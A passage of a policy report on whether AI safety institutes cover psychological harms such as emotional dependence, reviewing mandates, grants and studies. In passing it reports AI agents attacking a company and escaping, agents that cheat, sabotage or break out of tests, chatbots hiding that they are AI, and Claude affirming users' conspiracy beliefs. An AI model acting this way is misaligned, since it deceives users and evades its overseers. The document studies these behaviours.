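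Burnham's warning to MPs drew on a letter dated 29 November from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026). He read two passages aloud to the committee, and the MP Liam Byrne published a transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In the first passage, the directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, though they thought it highly uncertain how far this would go. In the second, they wrote that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", again stressing their uncertainty.

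Burnham then proposed four principles for international talks: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times reported that he wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to reach an agreement. None of the four principles excludes psychological harm, and a developer that was open about risks might well have to disclose evidence of dependence. But the passages Burnham chose and the figures he gave were about control and security. An institute whose directors are telling the prime minister that AI may advance faster than humans can oversee it will find it hard to justify moving many staff to other work.

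The AI Security Institute has nevertheless continued its work on how AI influences people. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. The tests cover five languages, in text and speech.

The institute's lack of legal powers has also attracted attention mainly because of security concerns. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A letter on the UK Parliament committees' website asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after this incident, or whether they were considering statutory requirements. If Parliament eventually gives the institute powers, it may write them with escaping agents in mind. A law that defined the institute's purpose around such incidents could make it harder for the institute to address psychological harm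 than it is now, with no such law.

### The American centre

The American institute also changed its name in 2025, and its purpose changed more than the British one's did. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would be the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems under voluntary agreements.

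Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Given those examples, and because he was writing about capabilities that may threaten national security, he was almost certainly not thinking of psychological harms. Taken literally, though, "demonstrable" might favour psychological harms, because researchers can observe them in people who already use AI products.

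Lutnick also asked the centre to look for malign foreign influence in AI systems made by America's adversaries. The American mandate therefore covers a chatbot's effects on its users' opinions when a foreign rival might be behind them, as with a Chinese companion app that nudged users towards Beijing's views. He gave the centre no matching task for American products, so an American companion app that left its users isolated would not be a natural subject for it.

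In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). This made the mandate harder to describe, because outsiders cannot check whether the framework includes persuasion or any other psychological effect.

### The European Union's narrow category

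The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. From August 2026, the AI Act allows the Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Such a risk must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and have a significant effect on the EU market. It can be a risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply. The code names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

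The code's definition is much narrower than the everyday meaning of the phrase. It covers using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The main concern is damage to democracy and fundamental rights. Clear cases would include a network of chatbots that gradually turned voters against a candidate, or a system that deceived a general.

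Suppose instead that a companion app tells a lonely man it will be heartbroken if he logs off. This is manipulation, but its target is one man, not a large population or a general. If the app says the same thing to ten million others, the developer is arguably targeting a large population. Someone would still have to show that the distortion was "strategic", which is difficult if the model merely learned during training that guilt keeps people talking. People can also become dependent on a chatbot without any distortion of their beliefs, just because they enjoy its company.

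The code could also cover dependence as a risk to public mental health. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies, and it mentions risks to public mental health as an example. This refers to psychological harm more directly than anything in Kyle's letter or Lutnick's statement. But while a developer must assess harmful manipulation in every case, it makes the first judgement about whether a risk to mental health is systemic. A company that profits from long conversations has an incentive to decide that it isn't. The Act separately bans certain manipulative AI practices.

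### Other countries

South Korea's institute has a legal basis in the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. The Act allows the science minister to run an institute that protects people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and maintains society's trust in the technology. This is close to the traditional engineer's idea of safety. The list is open-ended, so the institute could study mental harm, but legislators did not mention it.

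Japan's institute, which began work in February 2024 inside a government technology agency, has a much wider scope. Its guide to evaluating AI safety covers ten aspects of a system, including toxic output, fairness, privacy, and the prevention of misinformation and manipulation. India's institute, announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and other partners, and its early projects included work on bias and on detecting deepfakes. Both institutes therefore address bias, which Kyle told the British institute not to focus on. Governments have not agreed that a safety institute must leave social harms alone.

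Canada's institute, launched in November 2024, studies the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them, partly through outside researchers. Singapore's focuses on methods for testing AI systems and making them safe to deploy. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 to monitor and test AI and to share information about its risks and harms. All three descriptions are general enough to allow work on psychological harm, but none mentions it specifically. That leaves the institutes' managers a lot of discretion. Australia's institute, for example, could probably start a study of AI companions without changing its mandate.

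The early priorities of the institutes' international network were the risks of AI-generated content, joint testing of models, and common methods of risk assessment. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The new name describes a method rather than a particular harm. Members could use the network to agree on how to measure dependence, but they have not made this a stated priority.

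| Body | Legal basis | Stated focus | Psychological harm | Enforcement power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision; no statute | Serious risks from advanced AI, especially to security | Para-social relationships, manipulation and wellbeing named in the research agenda; unmentioned in Kyle's letter | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Decision of the commerce secretary | National security risks, standards, foreign AI systems | Unmentioned, apart from malign foreign influence | None |
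| EU AI Office | Commission decision and AI Act | Applying the AI Act, including to the most capable models | Harmful manipulation named, narrowly defined; public mental health given as an example of a further risk | Yes, through the Commission |
| Canada | Government decision | Risks of advanced AI | Unmentioned | None |
| Japan | Government decision | Broad evaluation of AI safety | Manipulation named | None |
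| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Protection of life, body and property; trust in AI | Unmentioned | None of its own; the ministry enforces the act |
| Singapore | Government designation of a university centre | Testing and safe deployment | Unmentioned | None |
| Australia | Government decision | Monitoring and testing AI; risks and harms | Unmentioned | None |
| India | Part of a government AI programme | Safe and trusted AI, including bias and deepfakes | Unmentioned | None |

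Most of the bodies in the table have mandates that don't mention psychological harm, and none excludes it by name. In most countries, the dispute is therefore about how much priority the institute should give psychological harm, rather than whether it is allowed to work on it.

### The British criteria applied to emotional dependence

Britain has published the most explicit criteria for choosing among risks, and they can be applied to emotional dependence. Its institute says it "draws on" these criteria, but it gives them no weights, so a risk may do badly on one and still be selected.

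Severity is the easiest criterion to satisfy. Dependence by definition impairs a person's life, and in the worst cases people may lose their marriages or jobs, or withdraw from anyone who could help them in a crisis. The institute asks only whether a risk has the potential to cause severe harm, so it does not need proof that such cases are common.

The harm must be widespread as well as severe, and the two requirements are harder to meet together. A pandemic started with an AI-designed virus would meet both, because it would badly harm a great many people. Dependence may be severe in only a few cases and mild in most. The agenda doesn't specify whether a harm must be severe for most of the people it affects or only for a large number of people. Dependence probably fails the first standard but could meet the second, because even a rare effect would reach many people when a product has hundreds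 of millions of users.

Dependence is a weak example of a threat to national security. A hostile state could conceivably use a popular companion app to extract secrets from a lonely official, and the institute's interest in parasocial relationships makes more sense with such a case in mind. But this only justifies studying a few people in sensitive jobs, not teenagers or pensioners. The weakness would matter if the first criterion requires every condition it lists, joined by "and". Since the institute's other work only makes sense if the conditions are joined by "or", it should not disqualify dependence.

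The most serious difficulty is the second criterion, that advanced capabilities should make the risk particularly worse. People became attached to Replika and XiaoIce when the models behind them were far less capable than today's. A companion needs to be available, agreeable and reasonably fluent, and cheap models have managed this for years. Bioweapons are different because a weak model can offer little that a search engine can't, and the danger grows with scientific ability. If dependence comes more from design choices, such as a character who sulks when the user leaves, than from capability, testing the most advanced models may be the wrong way to look for it.

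Still, newer models can remember months of conversation, speak in a natural voice and adapt closely to each user, and each of these abilities could plausibly strengthen users' attachment. A month-long trial could test this by giving some volunteers an older model and others a newer one, with the same product design. If the volunteers with the newer model found it clearly harder to stop, that would show that dependence belongs with the other frontier risks. If there were no clear difference, the institute would have good grounds for leaving most of the subject to others, even if its mandate covers it.

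The last criterion concerns solutions, and the institute can help more with some solutions to dependence than with others. Developers can make a model encourage its users to see their friends, but they need someone to check whether the change has worked. The institute is well placed to do this because it can compare several companies' models before release and earns nothing from longer conversations. It has less to offer people who are already dependent, who need a doctor, a therapist, or perhaps just a friend who notices that they have withdrawn.

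## What the institutes research and fund

The British institute does more research on psychological harm than its ministers' recent statements suggest, and its own staff do most of it. Its grants mainly fund research on other subjects. At least two grants pay for studies of how chatbots affect users' feelings or relationships, but those two probably account for no more than about 1% of the money announced for outside research.

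### Emotional dependence as a stated priority

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a Societal Resilience team, which monitors how people and organisations use frontier AI and assesses the risks for the government. In AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, a post from the summer of 2025, the team named four priorities:

- critical overreliance, meaning dependence on AI for decisions about energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications, where mistakes could cause widespread failures
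- emotional dependence on companions and other human-like systems, especially among young and vulnerable people
- fraud and crime, including more convincing scams
- financial instability, which could arise if AI agents make markets more volatile and help to cause a crash

The team looked for risks from current or near-term frontier AI that could cause serious harm and that it thought it could track and reduce. It did not require a threat to national security. Emotional dependence fits these criteria well, because many people already use AI companions and researchers can ask them about it. The team also wrote that chatbots had already influenced young people towards self-harm, and that government can study questions others might not take up.

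The team used "critical overreliance" more narrowly than the term suggests, to mean cases like an engineer trusting a wrong answer about the power grid. A trainee lawyer who never learns to draft a contract would fall outside it, closer to education and the labour market, which the team said it was interested in monitoring but did not make priorities. It did complain that AI tools were undermining learning in schools.

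For each risk, the team plans to map how people use AI, identify who is vulnerable, build ways to monitor changes, and test remedies. For emotional dependence, it could study who talks to AI companions and for how long, which users struggle to stop, and whether the problem grows as models improve. It could then test whether a remedy such as a reminder to log off helps.

### Where the grant money goes

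The institute's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, opened in October 2024. It began with £4 million, which the government said would rise to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Researchers could apply for up to £200,000, and the institute announced 20 awards in April 2025. Twenty grants of the maximum size would total £4 million, so spending the full £8.5 million would require more awards.

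"Systemic" here refers to the wider effects of AI on society, not the abilities of a single model. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explains that the institute wanted to prepare for much heavier use of AI within two to five years. The scheme therefore excluded work on the models themselves. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), a guide for applicants, states that a project on misinformation could study how to build users' trust in legitimate digital material but could not train a model to be more factual. By the same logic, retraining an AI companion to be less clingy would have been ineligible, but a project to help schools notice pupils who were dependent on one might have qualified.

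The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with a budget of £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world can apply for between £50,000 and £200,000, and according to AISI's *Grants*, they should propose research that would not happen without the money. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Emotional dependence is one of four priorities within one of these areas.

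The Alignment Project is by far the largest programme. It funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 awards and new partners, who brought the total to £27 million (AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The institute had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, or about £450,000 each on average. That average is more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum grant.

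| Programme | Opened | Announced funding | Awards | Size of each grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | £4 million, to rise to £8.5 million | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | 25 to 100 if all the money is spent | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million, including partners' money | 60 in the first round | £50,000 to £1 million |

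Some of this money comes from outside the British government. The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, several charities, and the Canadian and Australian institutes. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, more than the entire Challenge Fund. The institute expected to take applications for a second round in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

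### Projects on companions and relationships

The clearest example of a grant for research on psychological harm is the AI Security Institute's funding for "An Analysis of AI Companions: Friendship without Boundaries?". Maribeth Rauh runs the project at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, which Abeba Birhane leads. The university announced the grant in November 2025 but did not give the sum or the grant scheme (Trinity College Dublin, *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*, 2025).

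Rauh's team is asking how companion apps use deceptive interface design, such as a hard-to-find button for cancelling a subscription, how the chatbot's side of a conversation draws people in further and fosters emotional dependency, and what the apps do in practice with the data they collect. Dependency makes privacy more important because people who depend on a companion are likely to tell it things they would tell nobody else. A company could then use what it learns about a user's loneliness to decide when to offer an upgrade.

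The researchers will answer these questions by examining the apps' design and behaviour. This method suits the first and third questions well. For the second, it can show that a companion pleads with users to stay, but measuring how many stay because of it would take an experiment with people. The team promised a report in 2026 for policymakers, regulators and consumer protection bodies, and Rauh said she wanted to help make sure the apps are "not exploitative". Companies that make frontier models are not the main audience, and many of the changes the report might recommend, such as an easier way to cancel, are unrelated to the model's capabilities.

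Oxford is running the kind of experiment that could fill this gap, though on a different question. Florence Enock, a social psychologist, is studying whether months of using a chatbot change how people see each other. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomised controlled trial that runs from January to December 2026, and the institute's page *Dr Florence Enock* confirms that the Challenge Fund pays for her work.

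Enock's concern could apply to a married man who gets used to a chatbot that replies at once, knows a great deal and rarely objects to anything. His wife is tired, forgets what he told her yesterday and thinks he is wrong about his brother. He may come to value her company less, even if he isn't dependent on the chatbot and never discusses his marriage with it. The trial will also measure whether such changes affect people's willingness to help or harm others, and whether a chatbot's apparent gender matters. For example, people who spend months giving orders to a female voice might come to expect the same compliance from women.

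This counts as research on psychological harm in the broad sense, since it examines whether ordinary use damages relationships. But Enock may find that it doesn't, or that people who practise on a patient chatbot become kinder.

Some alignment projects touch on similar questions. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time and what trade-offs result. Their theory might eventually help to explain sycophancy, since a chatbot that learns to flatter is adapting to its user's preferences. But their stated purpose is to help people govern and control advanced AI, and counting their project as research on psychological harm would mean counting almost any study of how models respond to people.

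### A rough estimate of the share

The count is therefore at least two, the Trinity and Oxford projects. If the Challenge Fund spends its whole budget, the three programmes will have funded between 105 and 180 projects, so two would be 1% to 2% of the total.

The share of the money is probably smaller. Enock's grant must be between £50,000 and £200,000, and the Trinity grant probably is too, because a study of companion apps fits the Challenge Fund much better than the Alignment Project. Together, the two grants would then total between £100,000 and £400,000, which is 0.3% to 1.1% of the three programmes' £36 million, counting only the initial sum for the Systemic Safety Grants.

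If five of the 20 Systemic Safety awards, at £200,000 each, also dealt with psychological harm, the share would rise considerably, to about 4%, but would still be small.

The size of the Alignment Project explains much of the result. Without it, the same two grants could make up as much as 4.4% of the remaining £9 million. If the institute had divided the Challenge Fund equally among its four areas, and the societal resilience money equally among that team's four priorities, emotional dependence would have received about £310,000, well within the range for the two known grants. So the institute hasn't obviously neglected the subject within the Challenge Fund. It has raised far more money for alignment, partly from AI companies that have their own reasons to want that research.

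Even an exact figure for grants would cover only a small part of the institute's budget. The three programmes are worth roughly a tenth of its £360 million in government funding, and some of their money comes from elsewhere. The institute also spends money on staff, computing and in-house experiments, and it has done most of its work on how AI affects users through those experiments.

### The institute's own studies

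Anna Gausen, a researcher at the institute, described its human influence work in a talk to alignment researchers. She counts an AI system as influencing someone if it gets them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. Gausen (2025) explained in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that her team considers the subject urgent because of reported suicides, fraud and conspiracy theories. She also called it "foundational", because an AI system that can influence people could use them to escape human control. Both the broad view of an institute's job and the test-bed view are therefore present within the same team.

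By then her team had studied nearly 100,000 people. About 77,000 took part in research on persuasion, 16,000 in games that tested deception, and 3,500 in a trial of relationships with AI. That trial was the study closest to emotional dependence, and it included fewer than one in twenty of the participants. The imbalance in effort was smaller, because someone in a month-long trial takes up far more of the researchers' time than someone who has a single conversation.

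The relationship trial is the institute's most ambitious work on dependence. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and found that people came to want its company more while enjoying it less. They report the trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports the advice study planned in the institute's research agenda, and its full title adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being". *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with more than 18,000 people in Britain.

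If each of the 3,532 people in the relationship trials had taken part for five hours at £12 an hour, their payments alone would have come to about £210,000, more than the largest Challenge Fund grant. The institute may well spend more on psychological harm through its own experiments than through its grants.

The main publications on human influence with a known date are these:

| Date | Title | Subject |
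|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | *Should AI systems behave like people?* | Whether people want AI to be more human-like |
| 30 September 2025 | *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* | People's use of AI for political information |
| November 2025 | *People readily follow personal advice from AI* | Effects of advice on health, careers and relationships |
| December 2025 | Kirk and colleagues, *Neural steering vectors* | Attachment to relationship-seeking models |
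| 4 December 2025 | *How do AI models persuade?* | What makes conversational AI persuasive |
| April 2026 | *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Persuasion that leads to action |
| 28 April 2026 | *Ask Don't Tell* | How a user's phrasing affects sycophancy |
| 8 June 2026 | *RealityTest* | Whether AI systems admit to being AI |

The institute has also published a theoretical paper, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, in which Kirk and Summerfield argue that AI systems should respect people's psychological needs and protect their long-term autonomy as well as their mood. Three of the eight publications in the table concern politics. The studies of advice, attachment and sycophancy are the most directly relevant to harm to the user.

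*RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues), the most recent of the eight, is mainly about deception. It collected 3,152 questions from people in 49 countries to find out how they actually check whether they are talking to a machine. Only 31% of people asked directly. Others asked whether the speaker was married, suggested a video call, or requested a cupcake recipe, hoping an AI would reveal itself by supplying one.

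AISI's *RealityTest* then put the questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. When asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. An instruction never to disclose this cut the rate to between 3% and 27%. The maker of a companion app could easily add such an instruction. Most companion users know at the start that they are talking to software, but the researchers found that this awareness can fade.

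The most useful result for testing dependence is that a question's wording explained 26% to 37% of the variation in whether models disclosed, while the choice of model explained 10% to 18%. People's questions were also much more varied than machine-written ones. Scripted conversations with an imaginary lonely user could mislead in the same way if real lonely people don't talk like the script. An institute that compared two companies' models using one researcher's idea of how lonely people talk might rank them by how well they handled that researcher's wording.

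Another project studied two harms missing from the research agenda, the reinforcement of delusions and poor replies in a crisis. Researchers at Oxford, University College London and the institute built SIM-VAIL, which tests chatbots with simulated users who have conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis. These users also have aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with them or endorse something risky. The team ran 810 conversations between 30 simulated users and nine frontier models, an average of three per pairing, and scored every exchange for clinical risks. The University of Oxford reported that worrying behaviour was widespread but significantly less common in newer models, and that safety depended heavily on the user's condition and the course of the conversation.

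SIM-VAIL avoids the main weakness of the institute's single-question tests. Unlike a month-long trial, it is also cheap enough to repeat whenever a company releases a model. But it can't show what happens to a real patient afterwards.

### How this compares with cyber and autonomy

AISI publishes far more about what AI agents can do on computers than about human influence. It listed 97 posts on its blog from February 2024 to 26 October 2026, and labelled five of them "Human Influence". Ten have "cyber" in the title. At least a dozen more deal with AI agents that cheat, sabotage work or break out of their test environments, or with ways to control them.

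This is only a rough measure of effort. Some posts have no label, and a trial that took months counts the same as a quick check of one model's hacking skills. Financial instability is one of the Societal Resilience team's four priorities, but no title on the blog mentions it, so being a priority doesn't guarantee output. Still, none of the 18 posts after *RealityTest* is about influence on users. They cover subjects such as cyberattacks, biology, evaluation methods and the institute's own security failures.

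The institute's 2026 posts about particular new models, including GPT-5.5, Mythos and Kimi K3, covered hacking ability or unauthorised actions, and none reported a test for emotional dependence. The institute studies dependence and funds others to study it, but nothing in its posts suggests that it has made such a test standard for major models. It could do so without waiting for another trial, since SIM-VAIL already includes users with insecure attachment, who are anxious about closeness or avoid it.

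### Work by other institutes

None of the joint projects described on the British institute's blog concerns companion apps, dependence or users' mental health. In July 2025 members of the international network tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. The American centre worked with Britain on Kimi K3's hacking ability, and the Australian institute agreed to share research and evaluation methods. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, members discussed good practice in measurement. The blog's joint projects are only those in which Britain took part, so another institute could have studied companion apps on its own.

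Governments have jointly supported one review of the subject. The British institute coordinated the first, interim edition of an international scientific report on AI safety in 2024. A later edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), covers AI companions and finds mixed evidence on their psychological effects, with some studies linking heavy use to loneliness and others finding that chatbots relieve it. The report only reviews existing research, and the only funding from other institutes listed in the three British programmes comes from Canada and Australia, for alignment.

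## How common the harms are and what trials show about their causes

Many people use AI for company or emotional support. In a given week, well under 1% of ChatGPT's users show signs of serious trouble, and trials lasting a few weeks have found little or no average effect on wellbeing. People often confuse these findings, which answer different questions. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening and feels low. A survey would count him as a user, and the company's software might flag his messages as a sign of distress. But he may have felt just as low before he opened the app, so we can't tell from either count whether the chatbot made him worse, helped a little or changed nothing.

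### How many people use AI for support

The best British figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In a survey of 2,028 adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. If the daily figure held for all British adults, roughly two million people would be using AI this way every day.

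Kirk and colleagues found in their survey that, among people who had used AI for emotional purposes, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and only 5% had used products designed for companionship. An institute that tested only companion apps would therefore miss most of the emotional use, while one that tests general-purpose models already covers the products most of these people turn to.

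The survey's respondents were the participants in Kirk's trial, so they had all agreed to spend a month talking to a chatbot. The researchers matched them to the census, but people who volunteer for such a study may well be keener on chatbots than others of the same age and sex. The question was also broad, so the 33% includes people who asked a chatbot for comfort only once.

Definitions matter even more in surveys of teenagers. Kirk and colleagues cite a report that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI for companionship. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 12% for those who turn to chatbots for personal support. Both could be accurate, because the first figure may include teenagers who tried out a character for fun but didn't confide in it.

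Emotional use also looks much rarer if one counts messages instead of people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. This is compatible with the British survey, because people who use a chatbot for emotional support can still send most of their messages about other things.

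### What happened when a companion app went down

The British institute also studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a popular companion service. The forum has about 2.5 million members, who normally write around 33 posts an hour. During one outage of the service on 10 June, the rate rose more than thirtyfold. Many posts described withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety, depression and restlessness, and some users wrote that they were sleeping badly or neglecting their responsibilities.

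An outage is useful to researchers because it affects everyone at once, regardless of how they feel that day. The loss of the service almost certainly caused the surge in posts, but it is less clear what the surge measures. Thirty times the normal rate is about 1,000 posts an hour, so even if a different person wrote each one, only about one member in 2,500 posted in any hour at that rate. Members who weren't bothered by the outage and didn't post are missing from the data.

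The posts are also self-descriptions. A fifteen-year-old who writes that she is "in withdrawal" may be distressed, joking or copying the post above hers, and the institute's researchers had no way to examine her. They reported no comparison with an outage of something else people enjoy, such as an online game. The analysis is good evidence that some users feel strongly about losing a companion and describe the feeling in the language of addiction, but it can't show how many are dependent.

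### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI can see the conversations themselves, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for three kinds of trouble. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny percentage of them was a great many people.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
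|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give a reliable yearly figure, since the same people may appear in more than one week.

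A bigger problem is that even small software error rates have large effects when a condition is rare. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the software wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, more than there are real cases. It will also miss some real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Even the clinicians who helped it judge replies to such conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

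Even if the estimates were exactly right, they would describe the condition of ChatGPT's users, not ChatGPT's effect on them. Any service with 800 million users will have some who are suicidal. Of the three figures, the one for emotional attachment bears most directly on harm from AI, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But some of those users may have been isolated before they started using it.

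How often the model replies badly is a separate matter, and it can change quickly. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80% from the mid-August version. In difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o saw a smaller improvement, of 39% to 52% depending on the subject. The comparisons used different older models, so the numbers needn't match. Still, OpenAI both trained the model and designed the automated test, so an outside body could usefully repeat the evaluation.

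OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. That puts the company ahead of the British institute, which has not reported such a test for any particular new model.

### Distorted beliefs and borrowed decisions

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could leave a user "disempowered", defined as when the user has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that people did not have to read private chats.

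The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some, Claude told users that coincidences and technical glitches proved there was a plot against them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users how long to wait before sending them, and the users kept returning for the next message. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality.

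A conversation with the potential to distort a user's beliefs or actions may not actually distort them, so the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

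But the figures could also overstate what Claude caused. In the most common pattern, users sought the distortion and built on it. A man who already believes his neighbours are spying on him may ask a chatbot to confirm it, and the transcript can't show what he would have believed without the reply. He might have found the same encouragement on a web forum.

The classification is also fairly rough. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a classifier could reach that figure while confusing moderate cases with severe ones.

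About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Roughly 40% of Claude conversations are about software, which pulls down the overall rate. The rate could be much higher for a chatbot that people used mainly to talk about their relationships.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over that year. The researchers don't know why, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these higher-risk conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is awkward for developers who train models on users' approval.

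### Why heavy users can be lonelier without AI being the cause

Many observational studies find that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people. At least three explanations could produce this correlation. Chatbots may make people lonely by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Lonely people may also have more free evenings and talk to chatbots to fill them. Or something else, such as a divorce, a move to a new city or an illness that keeps someone at home, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

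*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that 90% of surveyed students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. A critic of companion apps might blame them for the gap, while the paper suggests that they may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. The figures fit both readings equally well, because lonely students may be more likely to start using the apps.

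Following people over time helps somewhat in identifying causes. *Living with AI Companions* reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. But prediction doesn't establish a cause. A man whose friendships are fading may start using a companion in January and feel worse by June because the friendships kept fading.

Researchers can also compare groups that formed without random assignment and adjust for the differences they know about. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes one such analysis, which found increases in several kinds of distressed expression among companion users. Some of these users also said they felt validated and rehearsed difficult conversations before having them with real people. Researchers can't adjust for differences they don't know about, and few datasets record events such as a best friend recently moving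 away.

A randomised controlled trial gets round this, because chance should spread the divorced, the newly arrived and the ill about evenly across the groups.

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab shows the strength of this method and how easily its results can be misread. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They then measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

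None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it socially, were more dependent on it.

The second result comes from a randomised trial, but participants chose how long to chat, so the lonelier ones may simply have chatted longer. Finding out would take a trial that assigned some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour. Everyone in the trial by Fang and colleagues also used a chatbot, so they couldn't compare having one with having none. The trial therefore doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness or that chatbots are harmless. It does suggest that, on average, an engaging voice is not much more harmful than text over a month.

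### A month with a chatbot that wants to be friends

The British institute's relationship trial tested how a model's behaviour affects attachment. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. They ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, professed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The team made these versions with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers can add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait.

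Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and came back a month later.

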